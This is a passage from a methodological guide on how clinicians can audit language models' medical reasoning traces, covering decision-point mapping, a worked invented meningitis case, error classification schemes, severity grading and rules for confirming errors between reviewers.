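4. Run some paired cases in which one fact changes the right answer. MamaBench, the benchmark behind the MamaReason study, consists of pairs with different diagnoses. Adding tetany to the question about the infant with the murmur has a similar effect.

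Suppose that reversing the step changes 48 of the 100 answers and rewording it changes 8. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 51, so the answers often depend on the trace. If the figures were 10 and 8, the physicians could still review the text, but the organisers should drop any claim about why the model answered as it did. A much smaller sample would leave the result too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. For example, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 MedQA questions and reported a faithfulness score of 0.50 for GPT-3.5, with a 90% interval from 0.18 to 0.77.

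Basu and Chakraborty paid only $1 to $2 per model for deletion tests on a few hundred questions, though long traces and repeated runs would cost more. Step 3 is impossible when the trace is hidden. Anthropic, for example, returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and developers have to send it back unchanged. Without a readable trace, the organisers can run only the paired cases, which show whether the answers respond to the patient's findings.

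## Dividing the reasoning into diagnostic and treatment decisions

Once the organisers have a readable trace, the reviewers have to agree on what unit to judge. They could mark each sentence, each numbered step, each medical claim or each decision about the patient. Their choice affects which errors they find. It also affects the error rate they report, because the same mistake can count as one wrong sentence out of nine or one wrong decision out of five.

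### Units of review

| Unit | What reviewers can find | What they can miss | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | False or illogical statements | Omissions, and advice that suits most patients but not this one | No preparation, many judgements |
| Numbered step | The point where the argument goes wrong | Omissions, and a second error in the same step | Little preparation, fewer judgements |
| Single claim | Exact factual errors, which they can look up | Omissions, and actions in the wrong order | Splitting up the text, then the most judgements |
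| Decision point | Omissions, delays and unsafe choices | Factual errors that affect no decision | A list for each case, then few judgements |
| Obligations of a suspected disease | Missing tests, neglected alternatives and hasty conclusions | Diseases the model never suspected | A profile for each disease, then many checks |

Reviewers can grade a model's reasoning sentence by sentence without preparing the text, but one sentence can contain both true and false claims. For example, "Give ceftriaxone, which covers pneumococcus and *Listeria*" is right about pneumococcus and wrong about *Listeria*. Reviewers who split the sentence into claims can fault only the false one. But even if every claim is true, the model may have left something out or recommended the right actions in the wrong order.

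Reviewers can also assess reasoning in numbered steps, a unit between single sentences and whole traces. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, had a model write its reasoning in two to five numbered steps. Another model then separated each trace into observations from the case, medical evidence, reasoning steps and a conclusion. Zhu and colleagues estimated that 15.3% of the steps accounted for most of the contribution to trace quality. Language models did the scoring, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, reviewers who mark every step spend most of their time on steps that contribute little. Reviewers need to know what the case required before they can tell which steps matter.

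### Key features in medical examinations

Medical examiners faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tested clinical judgement with long written cases that could take 90 minutes each and covered every stage of a patient's care. Farmer and Page (2005) explain in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills* that the scoring often rewarded candidates for gathering data thoroughly, whether or not they made good decisions. Experienced doctors were expected to outscore junior ones but did not. In 1987 Georges Bordage and Gordon Page proposed testing only a case's "key features", the few critical steps in resolving it. Canada's licensing examination adopted the method in 1992.

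The Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) give the example of a woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and has painless, bright red vaginal bleeding. The case has four key features. The candidate should consider placenta praevia, in which the placenta lies over or near the cervix, and order a pelvic ultrasound. The candidate should not send her home or perform a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding. A list of required actions alone would omit these last two features.

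The Council's advice on wording is also useful for audits. Each entry should specify an action, such as "order blood gases" instead of "exclude ongoing hypoxia", and should contain only one decision. Writers should decide on the patient's age and the setting first, because both can change which steps are critical.

The same example shows why a second clinician should check the list. Its scoring key lists a penalty for option 9, labelled as a fetal scalp monitor, but on the candidates' menu the monitor is option 7 and option 9 is a blood clotting test. An examiner who marked by number would penalise candidates for choosing a reasonable test.

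An audit needs a longer list of decisions than an examination. Examiners usually keep two or three key features per case, because testing more adds little to the scores' reliability. They also favour steps that candidates often get wrong. In a case of knee pain, for instance, they might give credit only for considering an infected joint. Auditors want to know whether the patient would have been safe, so they should list every critical decision. That includes decisions nearly all doctors get right, because a model may fail at steps that medical students find easy.

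### Decisions taken from case timelines

*OncoCoT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) automatically extracted decision points from 734 Chinese case reports on eight kinds of cancer. A language model put the events in each report in order and identified where the doctors chose an examination, made a diagnosis or planned treatment. It then wrote questions about those points using only the earlier events. In one case, a 33-year-old man had surgery for liver cancer. The question about his follow-up includes the laboratory's report on the tumour but not the later scans, which showed no recurrence. The reports produced 2,320 questions, or about three each.

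Another language model scores an answer by breaking it into items, such as individual tests or drugs, and comparing them with what the doctors did. Recall is the share of the doctors' items that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's items that the doctors also chose. On questions about examinations, OpenAI's o3 had a recall of 72% but a precision of only 24%, meaning the doctors had not ordered about three quarters of the tests it named.

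Reviewers who looked only for omissions would therefore favour a model that orders everything. But some of o3's extra tests may have been reasonable, because a case report records what one team did for one patient. For an audit, clinicians should list every acceptable action, including those the patient's doctors did not choose.

Yang and colleagues also had a model revise its reasoning until it agreed with later events in the case. The revised reasoning may be useful for training, but auditors should judge each decision on the evidence available when it was made. A doctor who gives antibiotics for suspected bacterial meningitis has acted correctly even if the cause turns out to be a virus.

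### The obligations of each suspected disease

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) starts from the diseases that the model suspects. For example, a model that proposes pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, should look for evidence on imaging, assess the patient's risk and consider other causes of breathlessness. Cao and Chen call these requirements obligations and collect them in a profile for each disease. The profile describes the typical presentation, the findings for and against the disease, the conditions that resemble it and the essential tests. It also lists any further information to seek and the criteria for settling on the diagnosis.

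The software compares the model's reasoning with the profile and labels each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has done a test yet, the obligation remains unresolved, because a missing result does not count as negative. This method can show when the model reached a correct diagnosis without ruling out a dangerous alternative.

Preparing the profiles takes a lot of work. For lung diseases alone, Cao and Chen processed 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the resulting profiles. But once a disease has a profile, it can be reused for every patient a model suspects of having that disease.

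Cao and Chen tested the profiles by using them to revise GPT-5.5's answers on 188 difficult lung cases. The score for planning investigations was 0.64 out of 1 with the full system and 0.33 with the profiles removed. Profiles written by specialists raised it to 0.66, so the automatically drafted ones worked almost as well. But a language model awarded these scores, and improving a model's answers is a different task from finding the errors a clinician would find. The method also hasn't been tested outside lung disease.

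Another weakness is that the obligations depend on which conditions the model considers. If a model diagnoses migraine in a patient with meningitis and never considers infection, it triggers none of the obligations for meningitis. The software can catch the mistake only if the migraine profile lists meningitis as a condition to rule out. A decision list avoids this because the clinician writes it from the patient's findings.

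Decision points are therefore the best main unit for most audits. Reviewers can use disease profiles to help list them, and can still check individual claims within each decision.

### The mapping procedure

The reviewer writes the decision list after reading the case and before seeing the trace, at the same stage as recording an answer.

1. List the decisions the case requires, including any dangerous actions to avoid.
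2. Beside each decision, note the evidence available at that point.
3. Mark the acceptable actions and any time limit, and name the guideline that supports them.
4. Read the trace and assign every step to a decision. A step may belong to several decisions or to none.
5. List the steps that match no decision and the decisions that the model did not meet.

A model can fail to meet a decision by choosing an unacceptable action or by not addressing the decision. Reviewers should record which happened, because only the second is a complete omission. A step in the model's reasoning that matches no listed decision may be harmless background, an unnecessary test, or a sound action that the reviewer forgot to list. If the reviewer forgot it, they should add the decision but mark it as a late addition, since the idea came from the model.

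Writing the list first helps reviewers find omissions because it gives them something to look for. Reviewers who judge a trace sentence by sentence assess only what is written, so they can miss what was left out. They can check for omissions at the end, but by then a fluent trace has influenced their idea of a complete answer. The size of this effect is uncertain, but organisers could measure it by introducing omissions into some traces and having half the reviewers write their lists first.

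### A worked case of suspected meningitis

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man arrives at a British emergency department with a fever, a headache and a stiff neck. An hour earlier he had his first seizure, which has stopped. He is awake, his breathing and blood pressure are normal, and he has no rash or allergies. The model's task is to recommend how to manage him over the next few hours.

The reviewer bases the list on two current guidelines, WHO (2025) and NICE's *Meningitis (bacterial) and meningococcal disease* (2024), which applies in England.

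| Decision | Evidence available | Acceptable action and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect bacterial meningitis | Fever, headache, stiff neck, seizure | Treat it as the working diagnosis at once |
| Take blood cultures | The same | Before the first dose of antibiotics |
| Start antibiotics | The same; no test result needed | Into a vein, within one hour of arrival and before imaging |
| Give dexamethasone, a steroid | The same | With or just before the first antibiotic dose, without delaying it |
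| Choose the antibiotics | Age 68, no allergies | Ceftriaxone or cefotaxime, plus amoxicillin or ampicillin for *Listeria* |
| Scan the head before a lumbar puncture | New seizure | No lumbar puncture until the scan shows that it is safe |
| Choose the level of care | Suspected meningitis, new seizure | Emergency admission with close monitoring; urgent critical care advice if there are signs of dangerous pressure in the skull |

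A lumbar puncture, which collects fluid from around the spinal cord, is the main test for meningitis. Under both guidelines, clinicians should preferably do it before giving antibiotics if it is safe and causes no significant delay. But a new seizure in an adult may indicate raised pressure in the skull, which can make the procedure dangerous. This patient therefore needs a scan before the lumbar puncture, but neither guideline allows clinicians to delay treatment for the scan. The correct order for him is blood cultures, antibiotics with dexamethasone, the scan and then the lumbar puncture.

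Some entries on the reviewer's list require judgement. NICE recommends dexamethasone when doctors strongly suspect bacterial meningitis. The patient has three of the four signs in NICE's main warning combination, lacking only altered consciousness. NICE allows doctors to strongly suspect the disease without all four, and WHO recommends the steroid on suspicion alone, so the reviewer lists dexamethasone as a required action. A reviewer elsewhere might need a different list, because WHO advises doctors to consider adding vancomycin where resistant pneumococcus is common.

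The reviewer now reads the model's trace, which is also invented:

1. Fever, headache and neck stiffness with a new seizure suggest bacterial meningitis.
2. Pneumococcus is the most likely cause at his age.
3. Take blood cultures immediately.
4. Because he has had a seizure, he needs a head scan before a lumbar puncture.
5. If the scan shows that it is safe, perform the lumbar puncture.
6. Antibiotics can make the fluid culture negative, so start them once the fluid has been collected.
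7. Give ceftriaxone, which covers pneumococcus and meningococcus, together with dexamethasone.
8. Admit him to a bed with close monitoring.
9. Vaccination has made some kinds of meningitis less common.

| Decision | Steps | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect bacterial meningitis | 1 | Met |
| Take blood cultures | 3 | Met |
| Start antibiotics | 6 | Not met: they wait for the scan and the lumbar puncture |
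| Give dexamethasone | 7 | Correctly paired with the antibiotics, but late because they are late |
| Choose the antibiotics | 2, 7 | Not met: nothing covers *Listeria* |
| Scan the head before a lumbar puncture | 4, 5 | Met |
| Choose the level of care | 8 | Met |
| None | 9 | Harmless background |

The model identifies the right disease but makes two errors, whose severity the reviewers grade separately. A reviewer reading sentence by sentence could miss both. Step 6 gives a real reason for a rule that suits most patients with suspected meningitis, but the rule is wrong here because steps 4 and 5 put two procedures before the antibiotics. The trace gives no times, so the reviewer can't tell whether treatment would start within an hour, but the order alone breaks the requirement to treat before imaging.

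Everything in step 7 is correct. Ceftriaxone covers pneumococcus and meningococcus, and this patient should receive it with dexamethasone. But ceftriaxone does not treat *Listeria*, and WHO recommends adding amoxicillin or ampicillin for anyone over 60. A reviewer with the list can see that no step includes this second antibiotic, which is the second half of that entry.

The late dexamethasone should not count as a third error, because starting the antibiotics on time would correct it too. Reviewers need a rule for such cases, or one mistake can make several later decisions look wrong.

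Both recommendations that the model failed to follow are strong, though WHO rates the evidence for each as very low certainty. The reviewer is therefore comparing the trace with agreed practice more than with trial results, and should record which edition of each guideline the list relies on. For other meningitis cases, reviewers can start from WHO's practical manual, which includes decision algorithms.

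### When reviewers divide a trace differently

Another competent reviewer reading the same trace might combine the start of antibiotics, the choice of drugs and the dexamethasone into a single decision called "treatment". A third might mark the nine steps and notice only the delay.

| Unit | Units in the trace | Faulty units | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, with the omission missed | 9 | 1 | 11% |
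| Broad decisions | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Narrow decisions | 7 | 2 | 29% |

Error rates therefore cannot be compared between reviews that divide the reasoning into different units. The share of traces with at least one serious error depends less on how the reasoning is divided, but it still depends on whether reviewers notice omissions.

Organisers can test agreement on the division before anyone judges a trace. Two clinicians independently list the decisions for the same cases, and a third person matches the entries. A simple measure of overlap is

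overlap = 2 × shared decisions / (decisions on first list + decisions on second list)

Suppose the first clinician lists the seven decisions above. The second lists six, of which five match the first clinician's and the sixth is "treat any further seizure". Ten of the 13 entries across the two lists therefore match, an overlap of 0.77. Kappa does not work here because its chance correction depends on how many possible decisions both clinicians left out, which nobody can count. The organisers should set the matching rules beforehand, including whether a broad entry such as "treat with antibiotics" can match two narrow entries or only one.

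Evidence from examinations suggests that clinicians can agree well on the main decisions. In a 1995 study described by the Medical Council of Canada, directors of clinical training from across the country received only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation. They named 94% of the key features the examination committee had chosen. If that figure pools many directors' lists, a single director would have matched fewer. The figure also doesn't show how many extra decisions the directors listed.

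Some disagreements are about whether a decision is essential or just helpful. Gauthier and Lajoie had experienced teachers sort the key features of teaching cases into critical, necessary and useful. Similar labels would let reviewers keep a debatable decision on the list without counting it as a serious error if the model leaves it out. The two clinicians can then discuss their remaining differences and agree on one list before reading the trace.

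Once the list is fixed, two reviewers can separately assign the steps to decisions, and the organisers can compare their assignments. If the reviewers give each step one main decision or "none", the organisers can again use kappa to measure agreement.

Reviewers can agree on which decisions a case involves and still disagree on how well the model handled them. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) divided emergency visits into stages such as triage, treatment and the decision to admit or discharge. Two emergency physicians then scored, on a five-point scale, how each new finding changed the likelihood of each possible diagnosis. They gave the same item exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, although this is a strict test because a one-point difference counts as disagreement. If organisers compare only the final verdicts, they cannot tell whether reviewers who disagree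 divided the case differently or judged the same decision differently.

### Questions with only one decision

Decision lists are less useful for most multiple-choice questions. The University of Ottawa's *Multiple Choice Question Format* (2022) specifies a clinical scenario, one question and five options, one of which is correct or best. The medical school's *Examination Question Writing Guide* (2023) describes a separate format, with several answers, for testing clinical decisions.

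The MedQA question about the young man back from Cancun requires only the cause of his symptoms. A doctor would also have to choose an antibiotic, consider testing for other infections and arrange treatment for his partner. The question doesn't require those decisions, so reviewers who listed them would find omissions in nearly every trace. The answer to the question about the infant with the murmur is an associated abnormality, which tests knowledge of a disease more than a decision about her care.

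The options can also reveal part of the answer. If one option for the 68-year-old man were "ceftriaxone, amoxicillin and dexamethasone", the model could recognise the right combination even if it couldn't remember *Listeria* unprompted. The Medical Council of Canada recommends written answers for most questions about diagnosis and treatment, and its examination data show that written answers identify weak candidates better than menus do.

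Some multiple-choice questions contain two decisions. For example, a question that asks for a treatment without naming the disease requires a diagnosis first. For examination questions, reviewers should list only the decisions the question asks for and any others needed to reach them, then check the rest of the trace claim by claim.

The organisers need open cases to look for omissions in patient care, and they can make them from some examination questions by removing the options and asking for a full plan, as in the meningitis case. The model then has to answer again, and clinicians have to write a new list of acceptable actions, because the original answer key covers only one of the decisions.

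## Classifying errors and grading their severity

For each decision on the list, the reviewers judge whether it is wrong, what kind of error it is, and how much harm could follow if someone acted on it. They should record the three judgments separately, because errors of the same kind can differ greatly in harm. For example, a model that confuses milligrams with micrograms gives a number that is off by a factor of 1,000. That could kill a patient if the number is a drug dose, but would do no harm if it is a laboratory value that no decision depends on.

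### Is the decision wrong?

A decision can differ from the reference answer without being wrong. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that searches hospital records to answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Some questions were simple, such as whether a patient was taking a certain drug. Others required checking several criteria, such as whether the patient qualified for a cell therapy. Two oncologists had answered each question from the same records, and a senior haematologist had settled their disagreements.

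The system gave 469 answers, 115 of which differed at least partly from the experts' answers. The haematologist then sorted those 115 into six groups.

| Finding | Answers |
|---|---|
| Error that could change a clinical decision | 33 |
| Error that would not change a clinical decision | 24 |
| Right idea, but incomplete or imprecise | 6 |
| Both answers defensible | 39 |
| System right, experts' answer wrong or incomplete | 11 |
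| No usable answer | 2 |

The haematologist judged 57 of the 115 mismatches to be clear errors, which is 12.2% of all answers. Counting every mismatch as an error would have given a rate of 24.5%.

Reviewers should judge each decision only on the evidence available at that point, which the decision list already records. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case has three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the full genetic results, and the model has to request every finding it wants. In one case, the early findings suggest myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, and the later ones show acute myeloid leukaemia. A model that diagnoses myelodysplastic syndrome in the first round is right, even though the final diagnosis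 is leukaemia.

The rule doesn't excuse a model that could have requested a decisive test and didn't. Reviewers can't mark it down for not knowing the result, but they should record the missing request as an omission.

### What kind of error is it?

Researchers classify errors for different purposes, and a scheme that suits one purpose can be awkward for another. Liu and colleagues wanted to know why o1 failed the 37 MedQA questions left after they removed the faulty ones. Two researchers, one a physician, started without any categories, independently read five of the failed traces and noted what had gone wrong. They then met, agreed on a coding guide, repeated the process with the next five, and continued until they had coded all 37.

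| Category | What goes wrong | o1's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | The model stresses a minor finding and neglects an important one | 11 |
| Therapeutic decisions | It misapplies a guideline, misjudges a risk, misunderstands a drug or settles on a plan too early | 11 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | It fails to connect findings to a disease mechanism, or treats before doing a necessary test | 9 |
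| Foundational principles | It misapplies medical ethics or statistics | 6 |

One information synthesis error occurred in the case of a 76-year-old man with lung cancer. The reasoning trace focused on his asbestos exposure and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking.

These categories describe real mistakes in terms that clinicians use, so they are a good starting point for reviewing exam questions. They are less useful for comparing models. Liu and colleagues chose the 37 questions because o1 had failed them, and three other models given the same questions failed only 19 to 23. Because o1 failed more questions, its 11 information synthesis errors can't be compared directly with the three to five that each of the other models made. These errors were 30% of o1's total and 13% to 23% of the others', and with so few errors that difference could easily be chance.

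Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed a finer scheme for *MedPRMBench* because it tests programs that check reasoning one step at a time. They had language models plant errors of chosen types in otherwise sound reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The scheme has 14 error types in three groups, and nine of the types are adapted from an earlier classification of mistakes in mathematics.

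| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundant step; circular argument |
| Soundness | Claim that contradicts medical evidence; contradiction between steps; knowledge applied to the wrong patient or setting; false claim stated with great confidence; missed safety check; fabricated finding; confused timing |
| Sensitivity | Skipped prerequisite; distraction by irrelevant details; dismissal of other reasonable treatments; wrong calculation; too few diagnoses considered |

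The five types with no counterpart in the mathematical scheme are missed safety checks, fabricated findings, confused timing, wrong calculations and narrowed differential diagnoses. For example, a model misses a safety check if it recommends a high dose of an anti-inflammatory drug to a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin. It narrows the differential diagnosis if it considers only a heart attack in a patient with sudden chest pain, who might instead have a torn aorta or a clot in the lung.

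One of their examples shows how a fabricated finding can go unnoticed. The correct diagnosis is immature teratoma, a type of tumour. Step 5 of the altered trace gives a result for alpha-fetoprotein, a blood marker for some tumours, although the question contains no such result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on the invented number, but the trace still reaches the correct diagnosis. A doctor who believed that number might not order the alpha-fetoprotein test, even though it had never been done.

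The 14 error types overlap. A mistake involving a penicillin allergy, for instance, could fall under three of them. Prescribing amoxicillin despite a recorded allergy contradicts medical evidence, failing to notice the danger is a missed safety check, and never asking about allergies is a skipped prerequisite. Zheng and colleagues allow several labels on one step. Reviewers can do the same in an audit, as long as they count the mistake once and choose one main label for the totals.

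MedPRMBench set targets for how often to plant each type of error, so its frequencies don't show how often models make those errors. About 41% of the altered traces in its test set contain a fabricated finding, but such findings were rare when Braitsch and colleagues examined traces that models had written without planted errors.

Braitsch and colleagues used a third scheme, adapted from the physician Pat Croskerry's work on how doctors make diagnostic mistakes. It has five cognitive biases:

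- anchoring, or holding on to a first impression despite contrary evidence
- confirmation bias, or attending mainly to evidence that fits
- premature closure, or accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly
- availability bias, or favouring diagnoses that come easily to mind
- search satisficing, or ending the search at the first plausible explanation

It also has three process errors, which are fabricated information, contradictions and overlong lists of diagnoses with no ranking.

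They applied the scheme to 1,008 evaluations, each covering one model's reasoning in one round of one case. Only 89 (8.8%) contained an error, which seems very low for models that often got the diagnosis wrong. This is partly because the scheme excludes incomplete workups, missed findings and incorrect diagnoses, which they measured in other ways. In the final round the models requested only about a quarter of the available information, and most of those gaps would not count as errors under the scheme.

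The labels also came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 evaluations. Two of the three models with the lowest error rates were other Claude models, and a model may grade reasoning that resembles its own too leniently. Clinicians reviewing the same traces might therefore find many more errors.

### What R-IDEA rewards

An error count only penalises faults, so a model can do well by writing very little. A trace consisting of "This is meningitis" might contain no false statement, but it gives a doctor no way to check the diagnosis. Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA, is a 10-point score for the clinical reasoning that doctors document in their notes, and it gives credit for what the writer includes:

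| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | Drawing the patient's findings together into a coherent account |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Listing possible diagnoses in order of priority |
| Explanation | 0–2 | Linking the findings to the diagnosis |
| Alternatives | 0–2 | Weighing competing diagnoses and the evidence against the favourite |

A score of 6 or more counts as high-quality reasoning. The meningitis trace from the previous section might score 4 out of 10, with 3 points for its summary, 1 for its explanation and none for the other two parts, because it never mentions another possible cause, such as bleeding around the brain. The low score reflects a weakness that the decision list did not cover.

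But correcting the trace's two errors would leave the score at 4, because both concern treatment and R-IDEA has no points for treatment. A response could therefore score 10 for a well-argued diagnosis even if it then recommended a fatal dose.

High R-IDEA scores are also weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. In the blood cancer cases, 91% of the evaluations scored 6 or more, but the models' average accuracy was 56%. Models with higher scores did tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models. One likely reason for the gap is that R-IDEA measures how well a model reasons from the findings it has, and these models often hadn't requested the findings they needed. Organisers can report R-IDEA alongside an error count, but they shouldn't combine the two into one number.

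### How much harm could follow?

The most practical first test of severity comes from the myeloma study. An error is clinically significant if a clinician relying on the system's answer would be expected to manage the patient differently from one who had the correct answer. Reviewers only have to predict what the clinician would do, not whether the patient would die or recover. By this test, 33 of the 469 answers (7.0%) contained a significant error.

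Clinicians can apply this classification fairly consistently. A second oncologist classified 46 of the 115 mismatches again without seeing the first verdicts. Agreement between the two sets of verdicts had a kappa of 0.67 for the six groups and 0.80 when Moll and colleagues merged the groups into three levels of severity.

The system made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the experts had disagreed with each other, beyond differences in wording, on 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors met the threshold for clinical significance, compared with 19% of the experts' disagreements. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts' disagreements were counted before the haematologist settled them, while the system's answers were compared with the final reference. The haematologist also knew which answers were the system's. Still, the gap is large enough that the similar overall rates are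 not good evidence that the system is as safe as the experts.

Significant errors affected 14 of the 200 simplest questions (7%) and 7 of the 90 hardest (8%), so reviewers can't skip the easy decisions.

The threshold's main weakness is that it includes changes in management that may do no harm. Switching a patient between two equally good drugs meets it, and so does withholding the only drug that works. Reviewers therefore also need a scale to grade the significant errors. Braitsch and colleagues used four levels based on potential clinical impact. Of the 93 errors they graded, 27 were low, 56 medium and 10 high. None was critical, the level for errors that could directly harm the patient.

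Finding no critical errors in 1,008 evaluations would put the 95% upper limit on the critical error rate at about 0.3%, by the rule of three. That limit is too optimistic because the evaluations cover only 20 cases and the grader may have missed some critical errors. Failing to request a needed test can be just as dangerous, but it mostly didn't count as a critical error.

It is tempting to replace these judgements with a formula. In MedPRMBench, each planted error gets a severity score:

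severity = 0.35 × share of steps affected + 0.35 × safety importance of the step + 0.30 × weight of the error type

The safety importance runs from 0.1 for a minor step to 1.0 for a critical one. If one critical step in a nine-step trace is wrong, the first two terms add up to 0.35 × 1/9 + 0.35 × 1.0, or 0.39. The same mistake in a three-step trace would give 0.47, even though it puts the patient in no more danger.

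A separate rule assigns each altered trace one of four severity grades, and 97% of the altered traces in the test set fall in the top two. Zheng and colleagues say the grades reflect how they built the errors, not physicians' ratings of harm. The rule is useful for selecting test material, but an audit needs clinicians to judge the harm.

### Rules for hard cases

Reviewers should count an error once, at the step where it starts, and mark the later steps that depend on it. In the teratoma trace, the error is in step 5, and steps 8 and 9 are its consequences. Counting all three would treat one invented result as three errors and penalise models that write longer traces. A later step is a consequence if correcting the first error would also correct that step. Otherwise, it contains an error of its own. The severity grade should reflect the worst consequence, since an invented result may be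 harmless in step 5 but dangerous in step 9, where the model uses it to choose a drug.

An omission doesn't appear as a step in the trace, so reviewers should record it against the decision the model failed to make. They should grade it as they would a wrong action, by asking what would happen to a patient whose doctor followed the trace and did nothing more. They shouldn't lower the grade just because a good doctor would probably notice the gap, since the same doctor might also notice a wrong dose, and reviewers wouldn't excuse the model for that.

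Reviewers should record faults of style in a separate column from clinical errors. "The patient has hypertension because the blood pressure is high" is a circular argument, which is one of the 14 error types in MedPRMBench, but it would not mislead a doctor about treatment. Repetition, such as explaining a case of appendicitis twice, and excessive length are also faults of style. An unnecessary test is a clinical error because it can delay treatment, expose the patient to risk or produce a false alarm. If a trace recommends an abdominal MRI scan for obvious appendicitis, reviewers should record a clinical error and grade the harm from the delay.

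Sometimes the trace reaches one answer and the model gives another. In a case from *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a baby was vomiting bile. DeepSeek R1's trace reached the correct option, abnormal development of the pancreas, but the model then gave the letter for a blocked intestine. Reviewers should mark the final answer as wrong and record a mismatch between the trace and the answer, without inventing a fault in the reasoning to explain it.

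### Grading the meningitis case

The meningitis trace delays antibiotics until after the scan and the lumbar puncture, and it omits the second antibiotic, which covers *Listeria*. The table classifies both errors under two schemes and grades their severity under two others.

| | Delayed antibiotics | No cover for *Listeria* |
|---|---|---|
| Category from Liu and colleagues | Therapeutic decision: misapplied guideline | Therapeutic decision: misapplied guideline |
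| Type in MedPRMBench | Confused timing | Knowledge applied to the wrong patient |
| Threshold from Moll and colleagues | Clinically significant | Clinically significant |
| Four-level scale from Braitsch and colleagues | Critical | High or critical |

The first scheme puts both errors in the same category. Its subtype for doing tests and treatment in the wrong order covers only treating too early, and this model treats too late. MedPRMBench separates the errors more usefully for a developer. One is about timing, and the other comes from giving a 68-year-old a treatment that would suit many younger adults.

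The two severity scales also give different results. Both errors meet the management threshold, because a doctor following the trace would start the antibiotics later and leave out one drug. On the four-level scale, the delay is critical because untreated bacterial meningitis can kill within hours, whichever bacterium causes it. The omission harms the patient only if he has *Listeria*, a less common cause than pneumococcus. A reviewer might grade the omission high based on the most likely outcome, but would grade it critical based on the worst foreseeable one.

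Both reviewers are careful, so the organisers have to choose a rule before the review starts. Grading the worst foreseeable outcome is safer, because the guideline recommends the second antibiotic to protect the minority of patients who need it. Reviewers can note the likelihood separately, so that readers of the final report can tell rare dangers from common ones.

### Do bias labels explain errors?

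Terms such as "anchoring" are convenient because clinicians already know them. Braitsch and colleagues argue that models and inexperienced doctors share the failures these terms describe, perhaps because both learn mainly from complete cases and get little practice in deciding what to ask. If that is right, training models to gather information step by step should reduce these errors.

The evidence for anchoring in their study has another explanation. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its final diagnosis was still not fully right in 212 of 323 cases (66%), which is consistent with anchoring on a first impression. But anchoring should also preserve correct diagnoses, and 156 of the 307 correct ones (51%) were no longer fully correct in the final round. That round required more detail, such as the genetic subtype of a leukaemia, and in most of these cases the model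 named the right disease without the detail. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring on an initial level of precision, but the same pattern would appear if the models had not requested the genetic results or could not use them properly.

A label can also conflict with the text it describes. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* attributes the error about the vomiting baby to anchoring on a blocked intestine, despite normal scans before birth and an illness that began too late for a complete blockage. But the trace ended on the correct diagnosis, so anchoring can't fully explain the wrong letter. The paper acknowledges that applying human biases to a model is speculative and depends on analyzing the written reasoning. The perturbation tests showed that this reasoning may not have produced the answer.

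Reviewers can avoid the problem by describing what happens in the trace, for example "kept the first diagnosis after two findings that contradict it". Reviewers who want to claim a cause can test it. If the model is anchoring on an early clue, moving that clue to the end of the case should change the answer more often than a rewording that keeps the meaning does.

Missing knowledge requires a different test. In another case from the same paper, a patient had porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blistering in sunlight. The standard first treatment is to remove blood regularly, but DeepSeek R1 chose a drug because the patient's iron stores were normal. The paper describes this as confirmation bias, but the error may instead come from missing knowledge that removing blood also works in patients with normal iron stores. The organisers could check by asking the model only whether the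 treatment works in such patients.

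## Confirming errors and measuring how far clinicians agree

A decision that one reviewer marks as wrong is only a suspected error, because the reviewer may have misread the case, relied on an old guideline or treated a personal preference as a rule. Confirming the error takes at least one more clinician, whose opinion is most useful when formed independently.

### Five ways to confirm an error

- Independent double review: two clinicians review the same trace separately, and an error counts as confirmed if both mark it.
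- Annotator and checker: one clinician marks the errors, and another reads those marks and corrects them.
- Majority vote: three or more clinicians review separately, and an error needs more than half of the votes.
- Adjudication: two clinicians review separately, and a third, usually more senior, decides wherever they differ.
- Discussion to consensus: the reviewers compare their separate verdicts and talk until they agree.

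To see how much the rule matters, suppose a set of traces has 2,000 steps, 100 of them faulty. Each clinician notices 70% of the faulty steps and marks 5% of the sound ones as faulty, and the clinicians' mistakes are independent.

| Who must mark a step | Faulty steps found | Sound steps marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 70 | 95 | 42% |
| Either of two | 91 | 185 | 33% |
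| Both of two | 49 | 5 | 91% |
| Two of three | 78 | 14 | 85% |

Because faulty steps are rare, a fairly careful clinician working alone flags more correct steps than faulty ones. Requiring two clinicians to agree removes nearly all of these false alarms but also misses half of the real errors. Requiring agreement from two out of three clinicians is a reasonable compromise.

Adjudication gives the same result as the two-of-three vote if the adjudicator is as accurate as the others and doesn't see their verdicts. It also takes much less work, because a third vote can change the outcome only where the first two differ, which is about 220 of the 2,000 steps here. A senior adjudicator may also be more accurate than the first two reviewers, but one person's opinion then decides every disputed step.

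Discussion can correct an oversight, but a confident or senior reviewer can also talk a colleague out of a correct verdict. The organisers should therefore save each reviewer's verdict before the discussion and ask for a reason whenever someone changes theirs.

### Why a checker gives weaker confirmation

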